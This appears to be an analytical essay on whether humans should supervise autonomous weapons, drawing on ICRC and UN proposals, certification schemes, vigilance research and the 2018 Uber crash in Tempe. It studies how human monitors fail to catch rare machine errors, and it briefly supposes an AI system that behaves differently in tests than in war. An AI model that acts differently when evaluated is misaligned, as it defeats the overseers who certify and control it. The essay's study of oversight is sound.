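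If a gun defending a ship fails to fire at an incoming missile, the missile may kill much of the crew. A wrong shot may waste ammunition on a decoy or, at worst, destroy a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Even if the wrong shot is as bad as losing the ship, the ratio of the two harms is only 1, far below 40, so the gun should fire without waiting for anyone. The supervisor is worth the interference for a strike on a building, where the ratio may be in the hundreds. A wrongful strike could kill several families, while blocking a correct strike may only mean another day of surveillance.

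Even with this supervisor, the weapon still makes 50 wrongful attacks for 97,902 correct ones. If a wrongful attack is more than about 1,960 times as bad as a missed correct one, supervised use does more harm than good, and the army should not use the weapon at all.

A better supervisor, who stopped 90 percent of errors and only 0.5 percent of correct engagements, would lower the break-even ratio from about 40 to less than 6. Hill and Gerras expect supervisors to do worse, not better, under time pressure. An officer who defers to the machine catches almost no errors, and an approval that arrives too late has the same effect as a refusal.

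The formula treats each engagement separately, so it leaves out Scharre's point that a supervisor who misses the first error may still stop the rest. A supervisor can therefore be worth keeping despite a poor record on individual shots.

### Whether the human or the interface decides

Davidovic gives another reason to doubt what supervisors contribute. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. When operators wrongly disagree with the software, the developers adjust the display or the training until the operators agree with it more often.

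In Davidovic's example, operators keep hesitating over legitimate targets that are next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading object from the screen, and the operators now correctly approve the targets. The combined system has become more accurate, but the operators exercise less control because the developers have removed the information that made them hesitate.

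In the formula, the change reduces the number of correct attacks that operators block. It could also reduce the number of errors they catch, because the object may one day be a real school bus. A test containing only false buses would measure the first effect but not the second.

Davidovic concludes that supervision may make a system look safe and draw attention away from better solutions, which can include not using AI for the task. The essay mentions killer robots that rely on facial recognition as a possible case. If a supervisor is useless, that can therefore be a reason either to let the machine run alone or to stop using it.

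### Moral costs and unknown error rates

Critics of autonomous weapons can object that the calculation counts only deaths and military losses. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings. Like Asaro, Heyns wanted a person to make each decision to use force, no matter how accurate the machine was.

One can add that objection to the invented example by counting a moral harm for each unsupervised attack. Suppose a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a missed correct one. The supervisor prevents 50 wrongful attacks, equivalent to 1,000 missed attacks, but blocks 1,998 correct ones, so removing the supervisor saves the equivalent of 998 missed attacks. Spread over 100,000 engagements, that is about 1 percent of a missed attack each. If the moral harm per attack were any larger than that, keeping the supervisor would be better. Heyns would probably refuse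 to put a number on the decision, but even a small harm matters when it applies to every attack. The harm counts against removing the supervisor only if the supervisor would really think about each attack, and Hill and Gerras expect an overloaded officer to stop doing that.

Heller replies that the people who determined what kinds of targets an autonomous weapon would attack have already made the decision, so the weapon itself decides nothing. Refusing to use a more accurate weapon also has moral drawbacks. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns against accepting "foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety", although it also insists that ethical conduct involves more than technical compliance.

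By reducing casualties, autonomous weapons may make it easier for democracies to go to war. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to them, though he thinks it applies to most modern weapons. The calculation above keeps the number of engagements fixed at 100,000. If removing the supervisor led to more wars or more attacks, wrongful deaths could rise even with a lower error rate.

A more practical problem is that nobody knows the real values of $p$, $s$ and $f$. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) points out that states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. An accuracy rate from one set of test data may not hold in a different battle. Bo also argues that human and machine errors are difficult to separate, since people choose the training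 data and the software then influences what people do. The mistake aboard the *Vincennes* is an example, because the crew made it while working with Aegis.

This uncertainty matters much less for a ship under missile attack than for a strike on a building. If a wrong shot is about as bad as a missed missile, the hypothetical supervisor is worth having only once the gun errs in about 1 of every 25 engagements, so the navy can be very unsure of the true rate and still decide correctly. For a building, where a wrong strike is perhaps 100 times as bad as a missed target, the supervisor is worth having at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 10,000. Telling those rates apart would take good data from realistic conditions.

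### From missiles to people

The argument for speed and accuracy has the least support when it is extended from missile defence to attacks on people. Ramos makes an exception for high altitude because the sky has little clutter and sensors can tell objects apart fairly easily, which is not true of a city street. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), older autonomous weapons had narrow jobs, while armed forces now want to use modern AI in a much wider range of settings. Decades of experience with ship defences are therefore poor evidence of how AI would perform in those settings.

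Davidovic would take the argument further. An operator might pick out one man because he is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. A base defence system might attack anyone who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two, provided the information is equally good and the system works as well without a person confirming each target.

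That condition is hard to meet. The person who wrote the description had to anticipate what the man might do, such as drop the launcher and raise his hands, whereas the operator can see what he is doing. Bo notes that many states recognise how difficult it is to train a system to identify people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. An incoming missile cannot surrender, so a missile defence system can have an excellent record without having been tested on this problem.

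Michael does not claim that machines can make these decisions yet. One of the podcast's hosts asked him when AI would make far fewer deadly mistakes than people, and he said that he didn't know and that the technology was "certainly not there". He would accept less risk in a densely populated area than when shooting at drones, and he said the Pentagon would not consider a system ready to launch if it posed a real risk to civilians.

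## The case for placing human control before launch

Michael's last remark concerns the decision to declare a weapon ready, which people make long before any attack. Supporters of the third position think human control belongs mainly in the design, the testing and the choice to launch. They agree with Hill and Gerras (War Room, 2026) that a person overseeing a weapon that acts at machine speed may be a supervisor in name only. Such a supervisor doesn't make the weapon any safer, so someone has to catch its faults earlier.

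### What Cummings would certify

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls her proposal "meaningful human certification". The name is a reply to "meaningful human control", a common demand in treaty talks that people have enough information, time and power to govern each use of force. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that this phrase has no settled meaning. It could require only that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or it could require that someone watches the weapon until impact and can abort. She thinks that launching a weapon hardly counts as control, and that people often fail at the task of monitoring one.

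One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. They had full control over their missiles, but they mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots didn't know.

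Cummings wants a senior decision-maker to certify that a target is legitimate and to specify under what conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the military branch that buys the weapon would certify that it can identify and hit that kind of target better than people would in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it responds to unexpected events, follows the rules of engagement and resists hacking. The burden of proof would be on them, under international standards that do not exist yet. Cummings would also end the American practice of indemnifying weapon makers against battlefield accidents.

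A certificate covers only the conditions it states. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already qualifies for certification against fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. It navigates by matching the scene below to stored maps, without machine learning, and can land within metres of a target over 1,000 miles away. Few targets are that predictable, and in 2019 she judged computer vision far too unreliable to identify moving or unexpected ones and wanted people to keep identifying them.

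For those targets, Cummings's position differs from the safety driver argument mainly in how to get the proof. A car developer can collect it on public roads because the safety driver is there to brake. Cummings argued in 2026 that weapons move too fast for that kind of oversight, so the proof has to come first. She wants much of it to come from physical test ranges, because the most common failures of self-driving cars appeared only on real roads.

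Certifying a weapon does not prevent people from choosing the wrong target. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the location it was given, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the mistake. Cummings concedes that such mistakes happen but replies that at least the line of accountability is clear, though this helps investigators more than it protects the people at the target.

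She rejects a ban on autonomous weapons because it would cover missiles that already outperform pilots, rule out future weapons that might make fewer mistakes than people, and do nothing to stop rogue actors. In 2026 she added that the AI in a weapon also runs smart-home devices and plans aircraft routes.

That last reason is weak, because a treaty can ban one use of a technology without banning the others. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, yet anti-vehicle mines remain legal and armies still develop them.

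In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) herself calls for a moratorium on generative AI that controls or guides any weapon, until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false outputs it presents as true). The moratorium fits her proposal if a technology that nobody can certify should stay out of weapons. But rogue actors would ignore a moratorium too, so their existence can't be a decisive reason to reject a ban.

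### The commander who launches

Horowitz told Schneider that the law requires a human to answer for every use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. Nobody could call back the radar-seeking missiles of the 1980s after launch, but the commander who chose to use one was still responsible for the result. He applies the same rule to a drone that flies to an area and compares its sensor data with images of Russian tanks until it finds one. A trained commander must understand the drone's limits and believe that launching it there is legal. Horowitz expects effective autonomous weapons to work without a data link, so live supervision would often be impossible.

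Horowitz considers a weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. He trusts armed forces to insist on this standard because their own lives depend on their weapons. That incentive works best against failures that endanger the army itself. Troops would soon get rid of a drone that attacked its own base, but they might want to keep one that destroyed every enemy tank and occasionally hit a civilian tractor.

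Schneider asked what good the legal rules are if a defence secretary tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general is left to object. Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's respect for the law, and a reason not to do business with it at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. But it does bear on autonomous weapons, because if all human control comes before launch, fewer people have the chance to refuse an unlawful order, which was Amodei's worry about the drone army.

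The comparison with old missiles also depends on how much the commander can foresee. Scharre's homing missile searches for minutes, while a Harpy searches for hours. The longer and wider the search, the less the commander knows about what the weapon will encounter.

Placing human control before launch may also divide responsibility among too many people. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that as human authority moves earlier, into design and authorization, it becomes harder to say who is answerable for what the system does. After a wrongful attack, the commander could point to the certificate, the certifier could point to the manufacturer's data, and the manufacturer could say the weapon was used in conditions it was never meant for. Clear limits on where and when a commander may use the weapon would make at least the manufacturer's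 excuse easy to check.

### Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

The ICRC bases such limits on law. It argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because no person decides anything afterwards. At that moment the user must judge whether every strike the weapon might make while active will be lawful, whatever triggers it and whenever or wherever in the area it occurs. The user can make that judgment only if there are few possibilities to consider.

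The type of target matters most. A tank or warship is military by nature and will still be military in an hour. A weapon that listens for a particular submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for it. But if soldiers have borrowed ordinary utility trucks, a weapon that targets those trucks may hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians, and the borrowed trucks stop being lawful targets when the soldiers no longer use them. People can stop being lawful targets even faster, by being wounded or surrendering, so the ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

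The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations expert group, contains a longer list of limits. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, area and number of engagements. They should keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. They should also make sure someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself. The draft is not binding, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition kept a November conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty.

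States have accepted similar limits before. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty against cluster bombs exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

### Ten square kilometres for half an hour

Such limits can greatly reduce the scope of a mission. Suppose an officer wants to stop enemy armour from moving through farmland and has 20 drones that attack anything resembling a tank or an armoured troop carrier. The officer could send all 20 over 200 square kilometres for five hours, or restrict the mission to 10 square kilometres of valley, half an hour and two attacks.

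Let $r$ be the number of civilian vehicles the drones meet per square kilometre per hour, $A$ the area, $T$ the time, and $q$ the chance that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. As long as the drones don't run out, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

$$E = r\,A\,T\,q.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 1 in 100, the broad mission leads to five wrongful attacks on average. The narrow mission leads to 0.025, or one in every 40 missions.

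Most of this improvement comes from each mission covering less land for less time. The army would need 200 narrow missions to match the original coverage, and together they would also produce five wrongful attacks. The limits reduce that total only if someone makes a fresh decision before each launch. If the officer checks new pictures every time and launches only where civilian traffic is a tenth as heavy, the total falls to 0.5 on average. It stays at five if the officer approves all 200 missions from that morning's map.

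The cap on attacks also limits the harm from a repeated error. Suppose the software was not trained on the local make of tractor and mistakes every one for a troop carrier. The broad mission could send all 20 drones against farmers, while the narrow mission would make at most two attacks.

| What goes wrong | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|
| A tractor outside the valley resembles a troop carrier | The boundary prevents an attack |
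| Refugees arrive an hour after launch | The time limit prevents an attack |
| The software mistakes every tractor for a target | The cap stops the drones after two attacks |
| An armoured ambulance with a troop carrier's hull drives through | None |
| Civilians take shelter beside a real tank | None |
| The officer marks the wrong valley | None |

The remaining errors need other remedies. Better target recognition might save the ambulance, so the people who certify the weapon should deal with that error. An officer who marks the wrong valley repeats the mistake made in Belgrade. The limits also have a military drawback. A tank column that arrives just after the thirty minutes are up gets through, and the officer will be tempted to ask for an hour next time.

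### Whether anyone can know what the system will do

The people who certify and launch a weapon have to predict its behaviour. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) calls human intervention in an AI war an illusion, because people do not fully understand how the systems work inside. Maoz's essay in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before an attack.

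Suppose software recommends destroying a bridge and displays the number of tanks this would delay, and an officer approves. If the software's calculation also relied on fleeing civilians to block the enemy's other road, the officer might have refused the plan had they known. Maoz wants more research into how AI models work internally, including work that borrows from the study of human intentions.

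One reply is that a targeting program may have no real intentions, so people should measure what it does. Testers can measure how often it errs, under which conditions and against what kinds of deception, and compare the results with the record of human targeting teams. They can also break a large system into small parts and test each one. For instance, a program that only flagged outdated maps would be easy to test and might have helped in Belgrade. On this view, an officer who fires a Tomahawk needs to know how well the missile performs, how it fails and when the rules allow its use, but doesn't need to understand its guidance algorithm.

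The reply suits Cummings's proposal well, since a certificate records measured performance, but it works less well for the bridge example. Testers who counted delayed tanks would give the software a good score, and they would discover its reliance on refugees only if they also measured harm to civilians. A system that behaved differently in tests than in war would also pass. Examining the model's internals could help with both problems, whether or not the findings are called intentions.

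The ICRC would not accept good scores alone. It likens using a weapon to firing blind if the user cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output, and it doubts that a commander could rely on probabilities to foresee what a complex swarm will do. Yet commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, because no two shells land in exactly the same place. Shells mostly land near the point the crew aimed at, but a weapon whose software misidentifies vehicles may strike anywhere in its search area. A tight boundary around that area would keep mistaken strikes within a small space, more like the spread of artillery shells.

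### When conditions change after launch

A commander's judgment of the situation may be correct at launch and wrong ten minutes later. Suppose that an important change, such as refugees arriving, happens in the invented valley once every five hours on average. If changes come at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 10 percent, during a half-hour mission and 63 percent over five hours. In practice, changes are likely to cluster around the attack, because the first explosion sends people running.

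The ICRC points out that the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Instructions issued in advance are not enough. An army may have to choose a slower weapon that lets a person intervene, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC (2026) therefore asks for limits before launch and effective supervision afterwards. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* also holds that earlier human input cannot replace control during use, and suggests that autonomous weapons may need to operate at human speed.

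Cummings wants the weapon itself to respond to unexpected events, and her standard for certification includes this ability. In the Technology and Society essay, she imagines a missile that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and steers to a less harmful spot, which its operators could not do today. However, unexpected events are the hardest to include in a test.

A cancel command would meet part of the objection without requiring a full-time supervisor. A commander who hears over the radio that refugees have entered the valley could call off the drones. The command works only if somebody notices the refugees and the enemy hasn't jammed the link, so the drones still need a time limit. The UN draft calls for deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism, which would let a state rely on a timer alone.

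### Certifiers who lack time or staff

Human control at an earlier stage may also become a formality. Cummings herself says the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing and evaluating AI. Annett and Giordano see a temptation to skip continued evaluation when commanders want a new tool quickly. Ample time doesn't guarantee careful review either, since planners usually have days or weeks to prepare a strike on a fixed target like the one in Belgrade.

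Unlike a supervisor facing an incoming missile, certifiers can repeat a test, ask for more data and have a colleague check the result. But a fault they miss will be in every copy of the weapon, whereas a supervisor who stops paying attention may miss one bad attack.

Software updates make testing a continuing task. The ICRC says states must review a weapon again whenever a modification alters its function or effects, including changes from machine learning. Suppose a full test takes six weeks and engineers update a drone every two weeks to keep up with enemy jamming. One team can test only eight or nine of the 26 versions produced each year. The army could pay for two more teams, slow the updates or decide that most of them are too minor to test. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for a review only when a change significantly affects targeting or the weapon's expected effects, so someone under the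 same pressure must decide which changes are significant.

If manufacturers and armed forces carry the burden of proof, as Cummings wants, a shortage of testers only causes delay, because untested weapons stay in storage. But an army that is losing a war may not wait, and those who must supply the proof also want the weapon. Cummings therefore looks to the United Nations, NATO and willing countries to develop shared test protocols. A shortage of supervisors is more dangerous by default, because weapons that can attack without approval can keep doing so with fewer people watching them.

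## Can people stay alert while supervising a machine that rarely fails?

A supervisor cannot judge or stop an error without noticing it. Investigators had unusually good data on one such failure, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, because the car recorded what its software detected and a camera recorded where the safety driver was looking.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

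The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
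| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
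| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

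Vasquez could have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 243 feet ahead and had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

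In footage from the car, the road looks almost black and Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited at the same hour found the street lighting good enough to see someone crossing. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That is a generous estimate for a driver at 44 mph who didn't know what to look for, but it is more than twice the distance at which Vasquez would have needed to see Herzberg.

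Vasquez was looking down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the same stretch of road on an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

### What Uber left to one person

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made the recording easier, and the change let Uber run more cars. According to the NTSB, the change also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

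The car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 drivers who had broken the phone rules in under a year, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also weakened the automatic braking. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second before any emergency braking. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limit, it would only slow gradually, even though braking harder would have softened the impact. The driver got no alert when the one-second wait began.

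The Volvo's own emergency braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

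Uber relied on a person for emergencies that an ordinary production car might have handled by itself. After the crash, it found a way to run both systems together, partly by changing the frequency of its own radar.

### Why attention falls when nothing happens

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of arrangement 35 years earlier, in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. One of these is watching for the machine's failures. Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

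In the 1940s, Mackworth studied radar operators and found that their attention declined over time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

Vasquez's account began streaming a television show before the car left the depot, and her 26.5-second glance came only about a quarter of an hour after it reached public roads. Boredom alone therefore does not explain what she did, and a shorter shift would probably not have helped. But the NTSB considered her distraction typical of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system properly because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* notes that people whose attention is fading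 also tend to turn to other tasks. This makes boredom and phone use hard to separate. A strict phone ban would remove one temptation but would not make the driver any less bored.

People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half the screens for one group and on a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether their mind had wandered. People missed the rare T more often, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The participants were volunteers at their own computers with no lives at stake, and they judged their own mind wandering. On the other hand, even the rare T appeared far more often than a good machine fails.

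People seem more likely to miss hazards when they are rare, even if the hazards are very dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which licensed drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether they had to react at once to avoid a collision. Participants were at least twice as likely to miss the most dangerous hazards when hazards appeared in 4 percent of clips as when they appeared in half. Some of these misses may have been accidental responses, since the gap for the most dangerous clips shrank when participants could correct their answers. In one experiment, warning half the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference.

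Professional experience does not remove this weakness either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

This means that better software can make a machine's supervisor worse at catching errors. In an invented example, a machine makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, and a busy, alert supervisor catches 95 percent of them, so 50 get through. Engineers then cut the errors to 100, but the supervisor now has so little to do that they catch only 40 percent. Sixty errors get through, and the improved machine does slightly more harm than the old one. The reversal happens only because the supervisor was so good at first. If they had caught half of the original errors, 500 would have got through, and the improved machine would have done less harm even if the supervisor had missed all 100 of its errors.

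The earlier calculation of when a supervisor lowers expected harm assumed that the supervisor catches half of the machine's errors, however rare they are. If the supervisor caught only a quarter of them when the machine erred once in 1,000 engagements, a wrongful attack would have to be about 80 times as bad as a missed correct attack to justify having the supervisor, rather than 40 times.

Bainbridge identified other problems with supervising a machine instead of operating it. Operators lose manual skills they don't use, yet they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. They also need time to understand what the machine has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes spend 15 to 30 minutes in the control room before a shift to get a feel for the process. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because the work provides so little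 practice.

### How long a driver takes to return

Researchers measure how quickly people recover from inattention by their takeover time, which is how long they need to regain control after an alert or a visible failure. Most of this work concerns alerts in Level 3 cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and counts takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it covers pooled 520 cases from the literature and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another analysis found an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers.

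A car that gives the average driver just enough time to take over will give slower drivers too little, and there are more very slow drivers than very fast ones. A simulator experiment may miss many of the slow drivers. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people reacted in 3.12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.62 seconds. Each went through 18 scenarios, so they had good reason to expect the next alert. An owner who has gone months without an alert may respond very differently.

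Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they have control of the car. In another experiment, reported in *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with nothing else to do put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but took about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Drivers who had been reading, watching a video or doing some other task took at least half a second longer.

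Recent data from real roads show the same delay. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 cars. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the car came nearer to a collision in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before, measured by how soon the two vehicles would collide at their current speeds. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

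In the same data, when drivers took over by braking or steering, about two thirds had begun to do so before the system switched off, so ordinary drivers often act without waiting for the car to hand over. But the study collected only takeovers, so a driver who never noticed a problem might not appear in it. It therefore cannot show what share of problems drivers miss.

Some alerts come too late for any driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in which the alert sounded about half a second before the car left its lane. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. According to Volvo's simulation, the company's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. With that warning, a driver who responded in 1.14 seconds would have had time to brake hard, but one who took 2.72 seconds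 would have hit Herzberg before responding.

Google's self-driving car project, now the robotaxi company Waymo, ran into this problem years before the Tempe crash. Around 2013 it let some employees use a prototype that drove itself on motorways, but told them to keep watching the road. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed the employees using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company dropped the feature and decided to build cars that would never need a passenger to take over. It still used trained safety drivers in its own tests, so its engineers evidently thought professionals could supervise the car even though ordinary users could not.

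### Whether trained crews do better

Safety drivers can reasonably be expected to be more attentive than car owners, because they are paid to watch and their employer can choose, train, monitor and dismiss them. Yet training and good reviews were not enough to keep Vasquez watching the road while nobody checked whether she was. She had completed a three-week course that included practice with pedestrians stepping into the road, and Uber had given her an award for her overall performance.

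Uber's wider crash record is hard to interpret. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in two, and in one of those the safety driver had swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. This may mean that safety drivers usually caught the software's errors, or that the software made few dangerous ones. The NTSB does not say how many miles the cars drove in that period, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from these figures. To measure what the drivers contributed, they would also need to know how often the software made a dangerous error and how many of those errors the drivers caught.

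When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed almost everything that the NTSB criticised:

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Camera on the driver | Recordings rarely reviewed | Chimes after several seconds of looking away and reports to a supervisor |
| Longest time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
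| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Uber's one-second braking delay | Yes | No |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The NTSB wrote that adding the second person and the new camera "begins to address" the failures of oversight, but it had no results on how well they worked. Uber also slowed the cars down and confined them to a one-mile loop, so even if the record afterwards were spotless, no one could tell from it which change had helped.

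A second person probably helps. If two people each missed 10 percent of hazards and their lapses were unrelated, only 1 percent of hazards would get past both. The true figure would be higher, because they sit through the same quiet hours and each may count on the other to watch. But a colleague in the next seat would also have made it much harder for the operator to stream a television show.

A camera that sounds a chime would almost certainly have caught the 26.5-second glance on the first lap, and a supervisor could have called Vasquez in before the second. But the camera only checks the eyes, so it would miss a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else. Much of the problem may be mental. Dewis and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people looked straight at a rare target and still dismissed it.

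The new two-hour limit is also four times as long as Bainbridge's half hour. A two-person crew could swap drivers every thirty minutes, but the passenger would need to rest between turns, so only one person would be watching at a time.

### Who takes the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer replied that Uber had removed the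 second employee and that a crash had been only a matter of time.

The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The defence said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. The NTSB concluded that her own phone was in the console, where she kept looking. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the point. If the defence was right, she was doing something for her employer, but she still wasn't watching the road.

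Before the plea, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, made a more general argument in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They objected that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with a reasonable person whose job is to monitor an automated one. The distinction matters because steering keeps an ordinary driver's attention on the road. If most people would lose focus in the same job, the fault lies partly with whoever designed it. But people who lose focus might still not stream a show, and the motion does not cover how common streaming was among safety drivers.

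People in Vasquez's position may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public criticism fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at that kind of flying.

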